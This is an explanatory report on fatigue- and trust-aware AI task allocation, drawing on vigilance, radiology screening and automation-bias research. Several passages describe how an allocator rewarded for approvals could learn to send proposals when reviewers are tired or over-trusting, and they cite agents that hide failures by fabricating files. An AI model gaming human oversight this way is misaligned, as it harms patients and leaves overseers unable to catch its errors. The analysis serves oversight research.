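# AI task allocation that exploits human fatigue, attention limits and deference

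## Background: assigning work with a model of the worker

Task allocation is the division of work among people and machines. An allocator is a system that decides whether a person, a machine or both handle each task, and when. It may be a short list of fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Some allocators also estimate the worker's condition, because a person's accuracy changes over a shift with fatigue, workload and trust in the machine. An allocator can use this estimate to avoid giving people work they are too tired to do well. A system that scores better when tired people miss things can also use it to raise its score, for instance by finding the hour of the day when people object least.

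In a radiology department, for example, scans queue up overnight, and the allocator controls four things. It assigns each scan to a diagnostic program, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the program's help. It schedules the radiologist's scans, so a hard case can come at nine in the morning or in the last hour of the shift. It sets how many scans one person reads in a day. It also controls what accompanies each scan, which might be nothing, a highlighted region, or a draft report that needs only a signature.

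A hospital rule that a doctor must review every scan fixes who does the review, but other settings still affect how good it is. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a single day, against a typical load of 50. One case can't prove that the load caused the error, but the error happened even though a human was reading the cases. Pairing a person with a machine doesn't reliably help either. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which the pair often did worse than the better of the two working alone, especially on decision tasks.

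### From Fitts's lists to adaptive automation

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. To decide which jobs should go to controllers and which to equipment, he and his co-authors compared people with machines. They judged that people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience after many years, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgment. Machines, in their view, were better at fast and powerful responses, routine work, calculation, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing several things at once. Later writers nicknamed the lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, the lists imply that designers should automate whatever the machine does better. Engineers have not abandoned the lists,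 and in *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) returned to them in an experiment on a physical task shared by a person and a robot.

Much of the human column is out of date, since computers now recognise patterns and reason inductively. Fitts himself dismissed the list-making as trivial eleven years after the report. The report's warning about monitoring has held up better. Its authors concluded that people who watch an automatic system through long quiet periods become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, so they recommended that machines monitor people instead. A radiologist who signs one machine-drafted report after another has a job worryingly similar to the monitoring they warned against.

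A fixed list also assigns each function permanently to either the human or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, treated automation as a matter of degree, examining how an operator controls an underwater vehicle with different amounts of it. Sheridan later set out a formal scale of levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the idea by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have a different level of automation. The diagnostic program might do all the measuring and comparing while the doctor still chooses the diagnosis.

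HAAS, an allocation framework that Pelechano and colleagues built for simulated software and manufacturing work, uses a modern version of the scale with five settings. A person works alone, leads with machine help, shares the task about equally, checks the machine's work before anyone uses it, or leaves the task entirely to the machine.

From the 1990s, researchers on adaptive automation varied the level of automation during the work in response to the operator's fatigue, workload or grasp of the situation. One assembly system described in the review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) tracks a worker's movements and estimates fatigue from the energy they expend. When the estimate passes a safe limit, the system gives tasks to the robot, and it returns them once the worker has recovered. This kind of allocator needs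 a continuously updated estimate of the individual worker's state, which a general list of human strengths can't provide.

### The human-state model, the objective and the proxy

A human-state model is the allocator's estimate of a person's current fatigue, workload, skill or trust, which it uses to predict performance. The model can be as simple as a counter, as in FALCON, the allocator that Zhang and colleagues describe. FALCON adds one to the count each time a case goes to the human expert, then uses a curve to convert the count into the probability of a correct answer. The curve rises at first, as the expert warms up, and then falls. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 90 per cent, rises to 100 and then falls towards 70.

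HAAS tracks each worker's fatigue, trust in the machine and skill. Fatigue runs from 0 to 1. It rises at a base rate of 0.07 per hour of work, adjusted for complexity and task switching, and falls with rest. Trust falls four times as fast after machine errors as it grows after successes. Skill decays when the machine has done more than 80 per cent of the work for several periods running. Pelechano and colleagues chose these numbers to agree broadly with research on fatigue and trust, but did not fit them to measurements of workers. Other systems tailor the model to the individual. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes one that allots rest on an assembly line according to age, body weight and gender.

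A high trust reading predicts that the person will accept the machine's next proposal, whether or not the proposal is sound. A designer could use the reading to slow the reviewer down at that moment, but it also predicts when approval will be easiest to get.

Which use prevails depends on the objective, the quantity that designers build or train an allocator to maximise. FALCON's objective is accuracy. Its allocator earns a point for each correct final answer, whoever gave it, within set limits on how many cases the expert receives. The main HAAS experiments use a weighted sum, with weights of 0.30 for quality of work, 0.20 for speed, 0.10 for cost and 0.40 for a composite measure of well-being, which falls as fatigue, monotony, loss of skill and exclusion from interesting work increase.

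Both objectives are easy to compute in a simulation, where the program knows the right answer or generates the outcome itself, but a hospital may learn the true diagnosis months later, or never. Organisations therefore use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what they want, such as approvals, signatures, completed tasks or the absence of complaints. An approval is decent evidence that a report is right if the reviewer was alert and much weaker evidence if the reviewer was exhausted, but the two approvals look identical in the log. The allocator differs from most systems with an imperfect measure of success because its own choices about timing, volume and presentation affect the attention of the person whose approval it counts.

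### Three kinds of allocator

Some allocators do not account for human limits. They may model the cases and each expert's average skill in detail, but they treat that skill as constant. Zhang and colleagues find this assumption throughout earlier work on deferral, the practice of handing a case to a person instead of letting the machine decide it. Such a system will send an equally hard scan to the same radiologist at the start and at the end of a long day. *Algorithms and the Future of Work*, from the US public-health agency CDC, describes the physical and cognitive risk. If designers maximise a robotic system's productivity without enough regard for its effect on human performance, the job can demand more than the worker is able to do. An allocator that leaves out human limits can therefore cause many errors, even though they need not help it meet its objective. If that objective is accuracy,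 each error lowers its score.

Protective allocators, such as FALCON, HAAS and the assembly system with the motion tracker, use the human-state model to keep people within their limits. FALCON steers hard cases away from tired experts because they give wrong answers. Its objective contains no term for the expert's comfort, and a minimum quota of human cases applies however tired the expert is. HAAS counts well-being directly. One of its sample rules hands the whole task to the machine when fatigue passes 0.90, which Pelechano and colleagues present as a safety exception for an incapacitated operator. The rule relieves the worker but also removes the only human check on the machine, so an allocator can serve either worker protection or system supervision at the other's expense.

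An allocator is exploitative if it scores better because of people's lapses, whether or not anyone intended this. A lapse is an error that a person makes because of fatigue, divided attention or misplaced trust, and would probably not make when fresh and attentive.

Suppose a diagnostic program sends a radiologist 100 draft reports, 10 of which contain a mistake. Suppose also that the radiologist approves every sound draft and catches nine of the mistakes in the morning, but only six in the last hour of the shift, in the evening. The radiologist then approves 91 drafts in the morning and 94 in the evening, but handles 99 correctly in the morning and only 96 in the evening. An allocator that aims to maximize approvals and controls the timing will do better by that measure if it sends its drafts in the evening.

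This can happen without anyone planning it, in which case the design documents would show no bad motive. If developers train the allocator on its own results, training reinforces whatever choices scored well, including late requests. The developers see the approval rate climb and may reasonably think the drafts are getting better. The allocator doesn't need an explicit human-state model, since the time of day, the length of the queue or the reviewer's recent speed can carry the same information.

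Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a closely related argument about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask a user for permission along the way. A tired user approves quickly. If training then counts the approval as a success, the agent can drift towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which weaken the user's scrutiny further. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this can happen even if developers do not target tired users, as long as users approve actions they have not checked well.

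### How much of this is observed

Psychologists have measured for decades how attention fades during long monitoring tasks, and experiments show that how carefully people check AI advice depends on how good it seems. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Those with the poorer AI spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select its candidate automatically. Better AI may therefore make reviewers less careful.

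Allocators that respond to fatigue exist mostly in simulation. The experts in FALCON's tests are performance curves with random errors, and the workers in HAAS are sets of equations. These studies can show that a policy succeeds if people tire in the assumed way, but not that real people tire that way or would work well under such a system. Human-robot research is closer to actual working conditions and measures people with sensors, but it mostly tracks physical fatigue, which is a poor guide to whether someone is still reading documents before signing them.

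There is even less evidence that allocators exploit lapses. Three brief searches in December 2026, covering the web, news and research preprints, found no documented case of a deployed allocator learning to gain from human lapses. Mitchell and colleagues call their feedback loop a potential one. They support it with evidence from related systems, including language models that flatter their users, which people nonetheless prefer and trust more, and agents that conceal failure by fabricating files or quietly substituting sources. The flattery findings make it credible that training on human approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but they don't involve a system choosing when or whom to ask.

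Employers already use software to manage workers. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of surveyed EU employers use AI for staffing decisions, while nearly half distrust it for that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) treats algorithmic pay-setting as established in app-based work. These findings concern how widely such software is used, not whether any of it benefits from missed errors.

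The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because ordinary records would not reveal it. Approval logs record who approved a proposal and when, but the approval rate rises both when proposals improve and when reviewers check them less carefully. To distinguish these causes, an organisation would have to check a sample of approved cases for errors and group the errors reviewers missed by hour, workload and reviewer.

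## Estimating how fatigue and workload raise a person's error rate

To plan around fatigue, an allocator needs an estimate of how likely a particular person is to get the next case wrong, given how long they have been working and how much else they are handling. Such estimates usually start from research on people who watch for rare events, which began with radar operators in the Second World War.

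### The vigilance decrement

Wartime radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research since Mackworth's 1948 paper, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging the observers to concentrate had no effect, which suggests that a banner in a review tool asking people to check carefully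 may not help much.

A count of missed signals mixes up different changes in the observer. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates two of them. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell a signal from a non-signal. The criterion is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one. If H is the share of signals a person reports, and F is the share of non-signals they report by mistake, then:

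- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and a higher c means more reluctance to report.

If a reviewer flags 90 per cent of faulty drafts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones at nine in the morning, their sensitivity (d′) is 2.56 and their criterion (c) is 0. By eleven, the reviewer catches only 80 per cent of the faulty drafts. If wrong flags have dropped to about 4 per cent, d′ is unchanged and c has risen to 0.44, so the reviewer can still tell faulty drafts from sound ones as well as before but flags drafts less readily. If wrong flags are still at 10 per cent, d′ has fallen to 2.12 and the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart. The two problems may need different remedies. Baddeley and Colquhoun found in 1969 that people report more signals, both correctly and falsely,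 when signals are more common, so changing the mix of cases might relax a criterion that has become too strict. Lost sensitivity probably calls for rest or giving the work to somebody else.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity causes the decrement. That year, one pair of researchers found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while another pair found that sensitivity fell. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found falling sensitivity in most of the conditions it covered, but critics later pointed to a flaw in the measurement. People on watch raise very few false alarms, so the false-alarm rate (F) is often close to zero. A stricter criterion then lowers the hit rate (H) but can barely lower F, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that did not occur. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn in *Beyond detection rate* that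 many common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity or criterion reliably.

Researchers can separate changes in criterion, sensitivity and attention by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report it, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. The criterion sets the curve's left-right position, and sensitivity sets its steepness. If the top of the curve stays below 100 per cent, people are missing even obvious signals, which suggests that they were not attending at all at those moments. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used these curves to compare the first and last blocks of a visual task for 99 young adults. By the last block, participants had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more attentional lapses. In this literature, an attentional lapse is a period when the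 person's mind is elsewhere, whether or not an error follows.

Later work mostly attributes the vigilance decrement to shifts in the response criterion and spells of inattention rather than a loss of sensitivity. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found all three changes in an online task. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes an experiment in which 356 people worked at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, conditions chosen to provoke a loss of sensitivity. The data gave decisive evidence against such a loss, and a reanalysis traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, supports the same conclusion. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted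 to rule out sensitivity loss in every kind of task.

During inattentive spells people guess, and as a watch goes on they increasingly guess that nothing is there. For a reviewer whose job is to approve machine proposals unless something looks wrong, that guess is an approval. A stricter criterion for deciding that something is wrong also produces approvals. Both changes would raise the approval rate of a reviewer who can still recognise a bad proposal well when looking at it.

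Checking documents also differs from watching for flashes and jumps. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed people four three-digit readings for a second and a half and asked which of two overlapping ranges the numbers came from. As the task went on, people had more inattentive spells but also estimated the averages more precisely, and the two changes partly cancelled out. A designer who uses the clock-watching curve to model someone checking invoices could therefore greatly overstate the decline.

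### Screening radiologists and image annotators

Breast screening provides some of the best data on errors by skilled workers. Experts read thousands of women's mammograms (breast X-rays), deciding each time whether to recall the woman for further tests, and many of the cancers they miss are found later.

Cowley and Gale (1997), in *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, used results from a British self-assessment scheme in which radiologists read a set of test films. They found no significant variation with time of day, but performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2011), in *The time course of cancer detection performance*, interpreted these results as a rising threshold for judging a film abnormal, so radiologists found fewer cancers but also correctly cleared more healthy women.

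A workshop study of 197 radiologists by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) found a change in the opposite direction, with readers wrongly flagging more healthy cases later in the morning. Specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. It was higher again in the early afternoon, and the radiologists' ability to find lesions did not change significantly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites the study as evidence that experts' performance drifts. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging quotes the researchers as explaining that late-morning readers called a case positive if they had any doubt about it. The study did not specifically examine fatigue, and a third of its test cases were malignant, far more than in real screening. A model that treated the 11-point drop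 as steadily accumulating tiredness would miss the afternoon recovery and predict easier approvals in the late morning, when these readers were flagging more healthy cases.

In the largest study, the cancer detection rate stayed roughly level over 200 consecutive readings, with no significant decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed a year of English screening records covering 1,069,566 women and 360 experts. They counted how many women's mammograms each expert had read since a break of at least 20 minutes, and traced cancers that appeared within three years of screening. Over the 200 readings, the share of women recalled fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent because experts raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The team's preferred explanation is again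 a stricter threshold, which in this case caused few cancers to be missed because English readers start out recalling so many women.

These data still don't rule out some decline. For every five extra women whose images were read, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, that interval runs from a drop of about a fifth in the odds to a rise of about 3 per cent. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, summarised in the English paper, found that by the hundredth case radiologists were detecting about 5 per cent fewer cancers than at the start and raising 19 per cent fewer false alarms.

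Pace may explain part of the gap between the clinic and the laboratory. A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has finished with it, while each jump of Mackworth's clock hand could be seen only once. English experts also choose their own breaks. In an airport study with 22 baggage screeners, performance declined over time when images arrived at a high rate, but there was little sign of a decline at a low or medium rate. An allocator that sets the pace could therefore help cause the decline that its human-state model is supposed to predict.

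Very long shifts seem to raise error rates more than long sessions do. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Their preliminary reports needed major correction 2 per cent of the time in the last two hours and 1 per cent of the time earlier in the shift. A second study in the review, of 2.9 million examinations, linked longer shifts and higher volumes to more major discrepancies. A human-state model probably needs separate terms for time since the last break and hours on shift, because the evidence for the two differs so much.

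Large declines in accuracy are rare among ordinary image annotators. Mou and colleagues analysed CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small pictures of subjects such as cats and trucks. Only 18 workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first, and nine of those had passed the dataset's attention checks. If every worker had stayed at the average accuracy of 95 per cent, one or two such falls would be expected by chance, so most of the 18 are probably real. The declines took different forms. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply, while another's accuracy collapsed for about 20 pictures and then recovered completely.

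For a test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of drift in accuracy over a working week from a study of trainee radiologists' reports and scaled it to the accuracy range of real radiologists. At that scale, the drift was too small to change which cases the system should hand to the expert, so they amplified it. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform. The gains they report show that an allocator can follow a strongly drifting expert, but are much weaker evidence of how many errors fatigue-aware allocation would prevent in a normal department.

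### Measuring workload

Hours and case counts don't measure how demanding the work is at a given moment. Workload is that demand relative to the person's capacity, and it can cause problems when it is too high or too low. In overload, tasks arrive faster than the person can handle them properly. In underload, so little happens that attention wanders, as it did for Mackworth's observers. A designer who only ever reduces workload can therefore leave a supervisor with quiet monitoring, which people do badly.

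The psychologist Christopher Wickens refined the idea of demand with his multiple resource theory, which holds that people draw on several pools of attention rather than one. Two tasks interfere more if both are visual or both auditory, if both use words or both use spatial judgement, and if both require perception and thought or both require a response. A radiologist scanning an image can listen to a colleague more easily than read a chat message. The theory can help a designer predict which tasks will clash and choose what to put beside the image, but it does not give an error rate.

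The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version they also compare the six scales in pairs to decide how much each should count, though many researchers just average the ratings. The score measures how hard the work felt, so a low score doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Someone whose mind wandered through an easy hour may report a low workload and still have missed things. Asking for ratings during the task is also a problem, because the interruption can restore vigilance, as Mackworth's telephone call did.

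A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a version of Mackworth's clock and also pressed a button at occasional flashes of light. As the session went on, they responded to the flashes more slowly and missed more clock signals, and on average they did best on the clock when they were quickest on the flashes. Half-minute interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both declines. The psychomotor vigilance task also measures reaction time, but without a main task. People press a key as soon as a timer starts, and researchers commonly count responses slower than half a second. The test detects sleep loss in as little as three minutes, so it is a reasonable check before a shift, but it doesn't show whether a person with fast reactions is reading the documents on the screen.

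Physiological signals can be recorded without interrupting the person's work. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Pershin and colleagues in which radiologists looked over images less systematically as they became mentally fatigued. Eye tracking is a fairly direct indicator of error, since an expert is unlikely to spot a small lesion in a region they never looked at, although they can also look straight at a lesion and dismiss it. EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, can distinguish alert from drowsy periods, and in laboratory tasks people discriminate sounds less well when drowsy. It is a less direct indicator than eye tracking because an alert reviewer can still approve something without thinking.

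All of these measures can show that a person's condition has changed. To estimate from a slower reaction or a patchy scan how likely that person is to miss the next fault, a designer has to calibrate the measure against the person's known errors, which are scarce.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The statistical model in the English screening study is a workable template for the calculation. It predicts each recall decision from the number of cases since the last break, the woman's age and whether she has been screened before, allowing for differences between experts and between centres. A designer would add hours on shift and a measure of case difficulty fixed before the person sees the case. Even then, an effect that the model attributes to fatigue can have another cause.

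If hard cases pile up in the afternoon, because complicated patients arrive late or readers put difficult images aside, afternoon errors will rise with no change in anyone's attention. The English records came from a trial whose design makes it possible to check for this. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes the plan, in which two experts read some batches in opposite orders, so that one expert's last case was the other's first. Recall rates fell through the session in both directions, so the mix of cases was not the cause. The trial was meant to test protective scheduling. The researchers hoped that two experts who tired on different cases would find more cancers between them, but changing the order had no effect.

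Once an allocator is running, it makes the ordering problem worse. If it sends hard cases to fresh people and easy ones to tired people, the tired people will look more accurate than they are, and a model retrained on those records will underestimate the effect of fatigue. Assigning a small random share of cases without regard to the person's state would preserve a fair comparison. After three hours of work, a reviewer has also seen three hours of mostly correct machine output, and the resulting trust can lead to complacency or approval fatigue that looks like tiredness in the log.

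People also choose when to stop. If fast, confident readers work through the longest sessions, most of the late data will come from them, and average performance may seem to hold steady or even improve. To address this, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, and found the same pattern each time.

Recovery needs a separate estimate. In the English data, experts returning after at least eight hours away began by recalling about 5 per cent of women. When the team counted any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break, the starting rate was 4.7 per cent. Short breaks therefore seem to undo only part of the shift in threshold. The fatigue curve in FALCON, Zhang and colleagues' allocator, assumes no recovery within a session and full recovery between sessions. But the trainee radiologists' reports suggest partial recovery around midday, which weakens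 towards the end of the week. Overnight recovery depends on sleep, which office logs do not record but airline fatigue models try to estimate.

Differences between people are harder to handle because there is so little data on each person. In the 2011 screening study, one of four readers recalled fewer women in the afternoon, another recalled fewer around lunchtime and at the end of the day, and a third showed no pattern. Personal traits don't predict these differences reliably. *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (2022) found that older adults kept up their attention for longer than younger ones, so giving older workers shorter monitoring sessions could be the opposite of what is needed. People also respond differently to remedies. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that sensitivity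 fell by 1.09 standard deviations over an 18-minute task without feedback and by 0.40 with it, and that the benefit depended on the person's cognitive ability.

One person's record provides little evidence of how fatigue changes their error rate, as a rough calculation for breast screening shows. An English screening expert must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and about 50 of those women will have cancer. Distinguishing an 80 per cent detection rate early in sessions from a 70 per cent rate later on, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 290 cancers in each group. That is more than eleven years of one expert's work, during which the expert's skill and the equipment would change. A practical model therefore has to start everyone on the group's average curve and adjust it for an individual only as evidence accumulates, so its predictions about a new employee are based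 on other people's data.

All of these estimates depend on somebody finding the errors. The English team could count missed cancers only because a national registry recorded later diagnoses, and they still could not count cancers in women who moved abroad or whose cancer appeared after more than three years. The Norwegian study left out missed cancers, so it could not measure what share of all cancers the radiologists caught. The research on trainees' reports used a draft's similarity to the version a senior doctor signed as a proxy for accuracy, so a mistake that both doctors made would count as agreement. Airport security partly solves this problem by routinely adding simulated threats to baggage images, because the system's operator then knows exactly what the screener should have found.

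An allocator's own choices also limit its data, because it can learn whether the expert was right only on the cases it sends to them. Mou and colleagues point out that if a system classifies someone as tired and stops sending them work, it can't detect when they recover. They suggest still sending that person an occasional case to check.

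## Estimating how readily people accept what a machine proposes

A well-rested reviewer can still approve a bad proposal because the last two hundred were fine. An allocator that estimates only fatigue would predict careful work from this person, so it also needs to estimate deference, meaning how readily someone accepts what the machine proposes. A break may relieve fatigue, but it won't change a reviewer's belief that the machine is usually right.

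Psychologists use two overlapping terms for this behaviour. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that is usually right. Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion against other available evidence (an error of commission if the suggestion is wrong), or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise requests for permission less as the requests accumulate, is harder to classify because either tiredness or trust could cause it.

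### Complacency in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Their 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

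After about 20 minutes, people whose machine followed a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose machine kept changing its routine. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because both groups had done the same jobs for the same time and differed in how predictable the machine was.

The effect also depended on participants having other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. A company that tests its reviewers when they have nothing else to do could therefore overestimate how well they catch failures when they are busy.

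Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias can also distort team decisions, so a second reviewer who sees the same suggestion may not provide an independent check. Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention.

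### A lapse or a sensible use of attention?

The word "complacency" implies that people should have checked more, which some researchers dispute. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued around 2000 that a missed failure proves little by itself, since even an ideal monitor with several jobs can't watch everything. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often a person should look and then show that the person looked less often.

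The objection is stronger when machines produce more than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees at the AI company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People with that much to read have to skip a good deal of it to make time for other work.

Dell'Acqua built a simple mathematical model of this choice for the study of recruiters. In the model, a machine gives each job candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The scores of good candidates have the probability density a·s^(a−1), and those of bad candidates have a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a measures the machine's precision. At a = 1 the score is uninformative, and as a grows, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the probability that a candidate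 with score s is good is:

P = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Reading the application properly guarantees a correct decision but subtracts C from its value, leaving 1 − C. Relying on the score is worth P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore reads the application only if P lies between C and 1 − C.

Suppose C is 0.1. With a = 2, the machine alone would be right 75 per cent of the time. The recruiter reads 80 per cent of the applications, and 1 per cent of the final decisions are wrong. With a = 3, the machine alone would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, but the recruiter reads only 41 per cent of the applications, and 1.6 per cent of the final decisions are wrong. The better machine leads to more mistakes, but the recruiter is still better off because the saved effort matters more to them than the extra mistakes. An employer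 who loses more from a bad hire than the recruiter does might want the recruiter to read much more.

The model overstates human accuracy by assuming that effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension would remain without that assumption, though a good enough machine would then outperform a poor machine paired with a hard-working human.

An allocator scored on approvals benefits when a reviewer misses a fault, whether the reviewer was biased or had sensibly decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. The reason for the miss matters more when choosing a remedy. Reviewers who skip checks because they aren't worth the effort should respond to more time, higher stakes or accurate information about the machine's failures, but a different task may be needed for those whose attention drifts even when checking is worthwhile.

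### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications were based on records from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare every decision with a real maths score. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

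The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work without an algorithm or with one that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the time. The instructions included the algorithm's accuracy. Recruiters judged four applications alone, then eight with the algorithm's help and feedback on their answers. The main results cover the remaining 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below combine the average for recruiters who had no algorithm and the estimated effect of each algorithm.

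| Algorithm's own accuracy | Share of advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent algorithm clearly put in more effort, spending about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent one. The effect on accuracy was much weaker, and the one-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also included the recruiters' confidence, the group with the poorer algorithm scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.06).

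Popular accounts make the finding sound firmer than this. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". Recruiters with high-quality AI had slightly higher estimated accuracy than those with no AI, although that difference could also be chance. Yet Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book by the business professor Ethan Mollick which states that they made worse decisions.

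The recruiters would have done better by deferring more, since always following the algorithm that was 85 per cent accurate would have beaten the group's average by about 11 points. They rejected its advice in 26 per cent of cases, although it was wrong in only 15 per cent, so they overturned correct advice in at least 11 of every 100 decisions. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort when they believe the machine is better, but it doesn't show that the people who followed the machine most made the worst mistakes.

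The algorithms' effects on accuracy were nearly the same in the first and second halves of the 32 applications, which helps to separate trust from tiredness. The recruiters with the 85 per cent algorithm did not have to be tired to rely on it, because they knew from the start that it was good.

### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately planted the machine's mistakes in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, whereas the mistakes in the recruiter experiment were the algorithms' own. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they described as an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

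| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. The comparison is between different mammograms, so part of the gap could reflect how hard the cases were. The system was also poor, with errors in 12 of 40 cases, and radiologists who used it for months might learn to distrust it.

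AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment, which Yan Chen's team published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted the cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases. In the 14 where the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the tool.

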